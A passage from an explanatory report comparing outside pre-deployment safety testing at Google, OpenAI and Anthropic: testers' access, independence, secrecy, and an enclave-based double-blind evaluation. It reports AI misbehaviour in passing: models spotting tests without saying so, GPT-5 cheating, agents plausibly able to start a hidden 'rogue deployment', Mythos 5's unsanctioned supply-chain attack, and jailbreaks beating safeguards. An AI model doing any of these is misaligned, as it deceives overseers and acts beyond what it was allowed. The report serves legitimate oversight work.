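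Models are especially likely to recognise short tests as tests, because realistic settings take time to build. An invented company with three employees, five tidy files and one easily found secret may look artificial. Outside testers of 2.5 Pro's hacking ability tried to avoid such clues by adding irrelevant data, incomplete information and active defences to their simulated networks. Testers can also change one feature of a scenario at a time to see whether the model's behaviour depends on it. The UK institute did this when it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the Future of Life Institute. But running five variations of a scenario fifty times each takes 250 runs for a single question about the model's behaviour.

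A model's written reasoning can show that it suspects a test even when its final answer doesn't. The group that tested 2.5 Pro on radiological and nuclear weapons looked at its "thought summaries", which are shortened accounts of that reasoning and may leave out a passing remark that the task looks artificial. Even the full reasoning can't settle whether a model suspected a test, because it may not write its suspicion down.

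### Pay, secrecy and the right to publish

Google paid the groups that tested 2.5 Pro for their time. Without payment, a small firm could hardly assign a team of biologists to one model for a month, but a paid firm hoping for more work might soften its conclusions. Payment for time carries much less of this risk than payment that depends on the result. Google has not disclosed how much it paid or whether it had other business with the same groups.

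Google told the Future of Life Institute that it does not log or keep testers' prompts or the model's answers, though testers share them with Google when both sides agree. The groups that tested Gemini 2.5 Pro did share them, so they can't be sure that their questions will still fairly test the next Gemini model.

Google has not disclosed whether the testers signed secrecy agreements, though it would be surprising if they had not. It also has not disclosed whether they could publish their findings. In its survey answers on independence, Google described the testers' freedom to choose their methods, but the institute's summary of those answers doesn't mention a right to publish, which some of Google's rivals did address. Google has not said whether the testers checked its published summaries of their work or could object to the wording.

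### Deeper access for METR

In early 2026 Google gave one outside organisation, METR, much more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that ran from 16 February to 16 March. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought. The companies also shared non-public information, such as how their own staff used the models, according to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026). METR says on its website that these companies have provided it with "access and tokens". Companies charge for model use by the token, a unit of text, so the free tokens cover part of METR's computing bill.

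METR studied whether AI agents working inside these companies might deliberately cause harm. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. The study was not mainly a check before public release, and some of the models may already have been in wide use among the companies' staff. However, the study does show that Google can choose to share a model's full reasoning with outsiders.

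METR also published under its own name. According to its summary, reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR first gave each company a private report, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence it used. That gave the companies real power over the text, but METR wrote that, apart from cases marked in the report, they had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers of Google's summaries of outside tests have no such assurance.

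### The double-blind pilot

The pilot that Google announced in August 2026 dealt with one of these terms, the secrecy of the test questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe its method in *Double Blind Evals* (2026). Many of them work at Google, and others work for the organisations that took part.

Trask and colleagues begin with evidence that secrecy matters, citing research that found leaked test questions in the training data of roughly half of 31 models. A developer can also cause this problem by accident, for example by training on stored customer prompts that include a test. In principle, a tester could avoid this by running the model on its own machines. But as far as Trask and colleagues know, no developer has given an outside tester a readable copy of a frontier model's weights for that purpose. In practice, testers have taken the risk that their questions will leak.

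The pilot used a secure enclave, a computing environment whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. The chip maker builds a secret key into each chip. The chip uses this key to sign a fingerprint of all the software running in the enclave, and outsiders can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. PySyft, a program made by the non-profit OpenMined, manages the exchange between the two sides. The procedure has seven steps:

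1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The tester gathers its prompts and its own code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power over it.
3. Both sides request the signed fingerprint and check that the enclave is running the software they expect.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions to practise with.
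5. Each side uploads its real material, blacking out any code that it wants to keep secret.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. A program confirms that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
7. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to the side or sides they chose in advance.

Google kept its weights secret, and the testers kept their prompts and the model's answers secret. AVERI, an AI-auditing non-profit, tested the model first, followed by the Singapore AI Safety Institute, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Anthropic and the UK institute had tried PySyft in 2024, but only with material that was already public.

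AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and AVERI's staff graded the answers. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Trask and colleagues reported that the method ran successfully but published no scores showing how safely the model answered.

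The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates a preview to 17 June 2025, and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) appeared on 22 July. The pilot came more than a year after the model became public, too late to count as external pre-deployment testing.

The pilot's secrecy was also incomplete. The team did not have time to rebuild Google's code for running the model out of open-source parts, so the testers could not inspect or check all of it, a limitation AVERI accepted. The enclave ran on Google's own cloud, and the team relied on Google's services to sign and verify the fingerprint. An enclave is supposed to protect users unless the cloud provider colludes with the chip maker, but here the cloud provider was also the company from which the testers were hiding their prompts. The pilot made cheating much harder than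 an ordinary API test does, but the testers still had to trust Google.

The checks cover the enclave's software, but the paper describes none that would show whether the weights inside match those behind the public product, so a developer could in theory supply a better-behaved version. Scale is another obstacle, because the pilot needed only one graphics chip, while the largest models will need many linked enclaves. Trask and colleagues say that the main bottleneck is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, rather than computing power. A company that releases a new model every few weeks would have to make both much faster.

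### Why developers limit access

Developers guard model weights because they are expensive to produce, contain trade secrets and could be used to cause harm if stolen. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, accepts that outside assessments can confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise, but it recommends them only "where appropriate" and wants them to be secure. Developers also have reason to limit testing time, since a month of testing for every new version would delay releases.

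Security is a strong reason not to send weights to testers' computers. It is a weaker reason to deny testers a helpful-only model that they reach through Google's own servers, since the weights never leave. A stolen login would still be dangerous, but Google accepted that risk with the version of Gemini 4 Argon that it gave to defenders. Google may reasonably be more cautious about biology, where the same model has fewer defensive uses. Security also does not explain why Google has not published the dates of access, the number of hours worked or the testers' right to speak.

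*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), by the research organisation GovAI, proposes addressing the security worry by having outsiders work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. GovAI argues that these embedded assessments allow deeper testing under stronger security controls. It recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Assessments would start with how companies monitor their own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned.

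### What independent testing would require

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter followed calls for embedded evaluators from several AI company leaders, among them Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The signatories set five conditions:

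1. Evaluators are independent and control their own text. No AI company owns them, does other significant business with them or makes their pay depend on what they find.
2. Companies use several organisations with different expertise and let them disclose their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may remove only sensitive details, within a time limit.
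4. Companies do not retaliate against unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive such a conclusion.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's senior staff who do similar work.

Google's known terms for 2.5 Pro meet parts of the first two conditions, since the groups chose their own methods and brought different kinds of expertise, but the terms fall well short of the third and fifth. The letter concerns embedded evaluators, so it would be unfair to apply every condition to a three-week test through an API. But the right to publish is no harder to grant in a short test than in a long one. The conditions look sensible, though some signatories run testing organisations that would gain work and influence from them.

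Apollo Research, which has tested Gemini, warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation may "not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions about a model. The five conditions directly address access and resources, but none obliges a company to act on a finding.

The letter points to an existing standard for independence, AEF-1, which METR used for its *Frontier Risk Report*. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes AEF-1 because its checklist covers whether evaluators work for the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not whether they recently left the company or have a job offer from it. By contrast, the journal PNAS treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant. According to Bak-Coleman, one person METR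 credited for work on the *Frontier Risk Report* had recently left OpenAI, and METR's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job.

This criticism bears on Gemini because few people can test advanced models well, and many of them have worked for the companies that build them. Asking testers about recent jobs and pending offers would be an easy fix. Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's fear of losing future access, a problem that is harder to fix. Google chooses its private testers and can decline to invite one back without giving a reason. A tester that depends on Google for its next contract has an incentive to be lenient even if nobody at Google asks it to be. Independent funding would help, but the incentive would remain as long as Google alone decided who tests the next model.

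## How does Google compare with OpenAI and Anthropic?

Google has given outside testers about as much time with a model as OpenAI has, and once gave them more. But the public generally learns less about Google's tests. OpenAI and Anthropic usually name their testers when they release a model, and some of those testers publish their own results. Google has tended to name its testers late, and none of them seems to have published its own report on a pre-release test of a particular Gemini model.

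All three companies changed their practices quickly, so the comparison works best between models released at about the same time.

### Late 2024: two government reports, none on Gemini

Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* named the US and UK AI Safety Institutes and METR as testers. Before the release, the two institutes tested the model during a "limited period" and gave Anthropic their findings. They published the findings 28 days after the release in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

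The US and UK institutes tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as its safeguards. On the US institute's 40 public hacking challenges, the model solved 32.5%, one challenge fewer than the best comparison model, which solved 35%. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and the model solved 36% of the apprentice-level ones, against 29% for the best comparison model. On a test of improving other AI models, where 100% meant matching the best human improvement, it averaged 57%, against 48% for the best comparison model.

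The safeguards results were the least favorable. US AISI got past the built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks, and UK AISI found that testers could "routinely" circumvent them. UK AISI kept its biology results private. Both institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

The institutes did the same for OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. Their tests covered three areas but not safeguards, according to their technical report, published on 18 December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

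Google launched Gemini 2.0 Flash in the same month as OpenAI's o1, and later said it had arranged no external safety testing for its Flash models. External testers did test the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro, so it is the fairer model to compare with o1.

| Measure | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | OpenAI o1 | Gemini 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 | 5 February 2025 (experimental) |
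| Testers named | US and UK institutes, METR | US and UK institutes, at least | None |
| Governments named | United States, United Kingdom | United States, United Kingdom | None |
| Access before release | Yes | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Length of access | "Limited period", days not disclosed | Days not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Findings published by the tester | Yes, with scores | Yes | None known |
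| Release to disclosure | Names on the day, results after 28 days | Results after 13 days | 132 days, without findings |

Google may have been ahead for a while in how much access it gave outside testers. By mid-2024 it had let some outside groups turn Gemini's safety filters down or off, and Anthropic had disclosed nothing similar about the UK AI Safety Institute's test of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June.

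### 2025: GPT-5 and Claude against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro

OpenAI named nine outside testers for GPT-5, according to the Future of Life Institute: CAISI, the UK institute, METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Pattern Labs, FAR.AI, Gray Swan's testing platform and Microsoft's AI red team. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, so eight is a better count of outsiders. The longest access lasted more than two weeks and at most three. Some testers had a helpful-only version, and OpenAI supplied early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

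When METR tested GPT-5, its staff had access to the model's reasoning and used AI to search it for signs of deliberate underperformance. They concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely and also found many cases of the model cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions meant to show whether anything about the model could make the results misleading. Outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro looked at summaries of its reasoning, at least in the radiological and nuclear work.

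Anthropic's record for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is thinner than OpenAI's for GPT-5. The Future of Life Institute lists two testers, the UK institute and Apollo Research. The UK institute got an early version on 22 September 2025, one week before release, which is a very short test by the standards of either rival. But it wrote up its findings under its own name in November, along with results for Claude Opus 4.1 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5.

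| Measure | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 7 August 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 25 March 2025 (experimental) | 18 November 2025 (preview) |
| Testers named | Nine | UK institute, Apollo Research | Three, in August | Three, in December |
| Governments named | United States, United Kingdom | United Kingdom | United Kingdom, in August | None tied to this model |
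| Access before release | Yes | Yes | UK institute: no. Private groups: mainly a later preview | Probably |
| Longest access | Over 2 weeks, up to 3 | About a week for the UK institute | Over 3 weeks, up to 5 | Not disclosed |
| Deepest access | Helpful-only version | Not disclosed | Filters off | Not disclosed |
| Findings published by the tester | Yes, by METR | Yes, by the UK institute | None known | None known |
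| Release to disclosure | Same day | Same day | 84 days | Same day, names after 23 days |

Google's figure for length flatters it, since most of that testing came after the public release. OpenAI's advantage in depth is more solid.

Google closed much of the gap with Gemini 3 Pro, when it published outside findings on launch day, though only in its own words.

### Spring 2026: Google answers more questions than Anthropic

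The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) provides the most even comparison because the institute sent every company the same questions. It covers GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Google's safety page left open whether outsiders had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Google confirmed in its answers that they had. They tested it for dangers involving weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, and Google named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among them. Google also said that it had made "very minor" fine-tuning changes between the version it tested and the one it released, and that the summary in the model card did not mention these changes. It added that Gemini 3 Pro was its last "new" flagship model for the purposes of its Frontier Safety Framework.

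| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers named | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI and two governments | UK institute | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
| Governments named | United States, United Kingdom | United Kingdom | None |
| Access before release | Yes | Yes | Yes, by Google's account |
| Longest access | Over 2 weeks, up to 3 | Not disclosed | Over 2 weeks, up to 3 |
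| Deepest access | Helpful-only version, with written reasoning on request | Written reasoning, for the alignment tests | Filters off, in each tester's own subject |
| Findings published by the tester | Yes, by the UK institute | None known | None known |
| Where the names appeared | OpenAI's system card | Anthropic's system card | Survey answers published in July, five months after the preview |

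(A system card is OpenAI's and Anthropic's name for a long model card.)

OpenAI shared the most with the UK institute. It supplied prototypes of its safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. Attackers would normally have none of this, so the institute could look for weaknesses much more efficiently than they could.

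Google answered every question in the survey's section on external testing, while Anthropic left blank the questions on the depth and length of access and the limits on use. The answers also suggest that the time Google gives its testers has fallen from more than three weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro to between two and three weeks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same range as OpenAI's.

### Autumn 2026: GPT-6 Astra, Mythos and Fable against Gemini 4

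The index's evidence stops on 3 June 2026, so it doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra, Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. The easiest way to compare them all is by what a government tester has published. AISI has evaluated Claude Mythos Preview (the first Mythos model) and GPT-6 Astra, and in October it published an inquiry into why Mythos 5 had carried out an unsanctioned supply-chain attack during one of AISI's tests. No title or summary of an AISI publication mentions Gemini 4 or Fable 5, which is one of Anthropic's main models.

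Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon names no testers in its headings, and nobody has disclosed how long the US government had access or how deep that access was.

### What the rankings measure

The Future of Life Institute's summer index gave Anthropic an overall score of 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. Anthropic's score is a C+ and Google DeepMind's is a C. The institute lists OpenAI's grade as a C in one place and a C+ in another.

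The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and grade each company in the domains they know, using a fixed description of what each letter grade requires. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

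External pre-deployment testing is one of the six indicators under risk assessment. If the experts weighted those six equally, it would make up a sixth of a sixth of the overall score, or about 3%. Raising Google from a C to an A on that indicator would add roughly 0.06 to its score, and Anthropic's lead is 0.65. The ranking is therefore very weak evidence of who runs the best outside tests. All three companies got a C+ in risk assessment, although two reviewers thought OpenAI's coverage was the broadest, and the institute placed Google slightly behind the other two because Google's model cards gave less detail.

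The index also partly rewards disclosure. One indicator is whether a company completed the institute's own survey, and several others concern what companies publish. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice because companies control what they disclose. If Google ran an excellent outside test but did not disclose it, the experts would have nothing to grade. That is reasonable for an index meant to encourage disclosure, but a low grade is not evidence that Google skipped a test.

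Comparisons can also leave out public evidence. The institute found no mention of independent review of safety evaluations for any of the nine companies' flagship models. However, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk in which METR had access to an unredacted draft. The institute may have left this out because the review covered models older than Opus 4.7.

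### METR inside Anthropic

METR had the deepest outside access on record when it assessed whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessment took 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed internal performance data on released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR accepted free tokens from Anthropic but no payment, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

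METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was not pre-deployment testing, since it examined the company's rate of progress and not whether a particular model was safe to release. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. It wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. But METR had kept the right to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

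Anthropic went further while that work was still under way. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

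Google has no known equivalent to METR's recent work with OpenAI and Anthropic. The closest is METR's pilot of early 2026, in which Google gave METR broadly what its rivals gave. OpenAI and Anthropic have since gone further in public. METR's home page features an assessment of Anthropic alone and attacks by METR staff on the systems that both companies use to monitor their own AI agents, but it lists no such work on Google. Google and METR may have a similar arrangement that neither has announced.

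### OpenAI's and Anthropic's own lapses

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after the model was in broad use inside the company, and it had reported the same for GPT-5. If internal use of either model had been dangerous, the outside tests would have come too late to prevent harm. Google has not disclosed whether outside testing of its models finishes before or after broad internal use. OpenAI also has the final say over what its system cards contain, and its testers need approval to publish pre-release results. It has no written policy requiring it to alert authorities when a model exceeds its own limit for unacceptable risk, whereas Google says in its framework that it "aims" to share such information.

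Anthropic released Claude 3 and Mythos 5.1 before the UK institute could test them. METR's staff reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR (2026) wrote that one problem was that Anthropic relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and questions that were too coarse.

METR was milder about the next report, in August. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

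The public knows about several of these faults because Anthropic let METR read its private reports and publish criticism of them. No outsider is known to have published a similar review of a Google safety report, and this difference in published scrutiny would favour Google in a simple count of known lapses.

### Why does Google disclose less?

Google's late agreement with the American government explains part of the record. Because Google had no such agreement in late 2024, a joint American and British test of Gemini 2.0 was unlikely. But the UK institute published its results on GPT-5.5 and Mythos without an American partner, and it apparently already had access to some Gemini models in 2024. The date of a government agreement also has no bearing on whether Google names a private firm that tested its models.

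Google also releases many models and puts them into far more products than Anthropic does. This is a fair reason to leave out the cheaper Flash models, and perhaps to publish paperwork late. It doesn't justify doing so for the flagship models compared here, and naming a tester in a report that already summarises the tester's findings takes only one line.

Legal caution is harder to assess, because outsiders don't know what Google's lawyers advise. Regulators and claimants have more reason to pursue a company of Google's size than a start-up, and an outsider's blunt finding could later be used in court. Legal caution would fit Google's insistence on writing the summaries itself. It fits the missing names less well, since Google has kept naming the same three firms elsewhere, most recently to the Future of Life Institute.

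The best explanation is that Google gives this kind of disclosure a low priority. It has given fairly full answers when a journalist or surveyor asked, but has not routinely published that information when it releases a model. This would also explain why Google's testing looks closer to its rivals' in the survey than in its own documents.

Google's choice of testers probably also matters. OpenAI says CAISI, the UK institute and METR have no financial ties to it, and METR and the UK institute have published their own findings on its models. The testers Google has named for Gemini 3.1 Pro are all private organisations, and Google decides whether to hire them again. Google did accept METR for the pilot, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.
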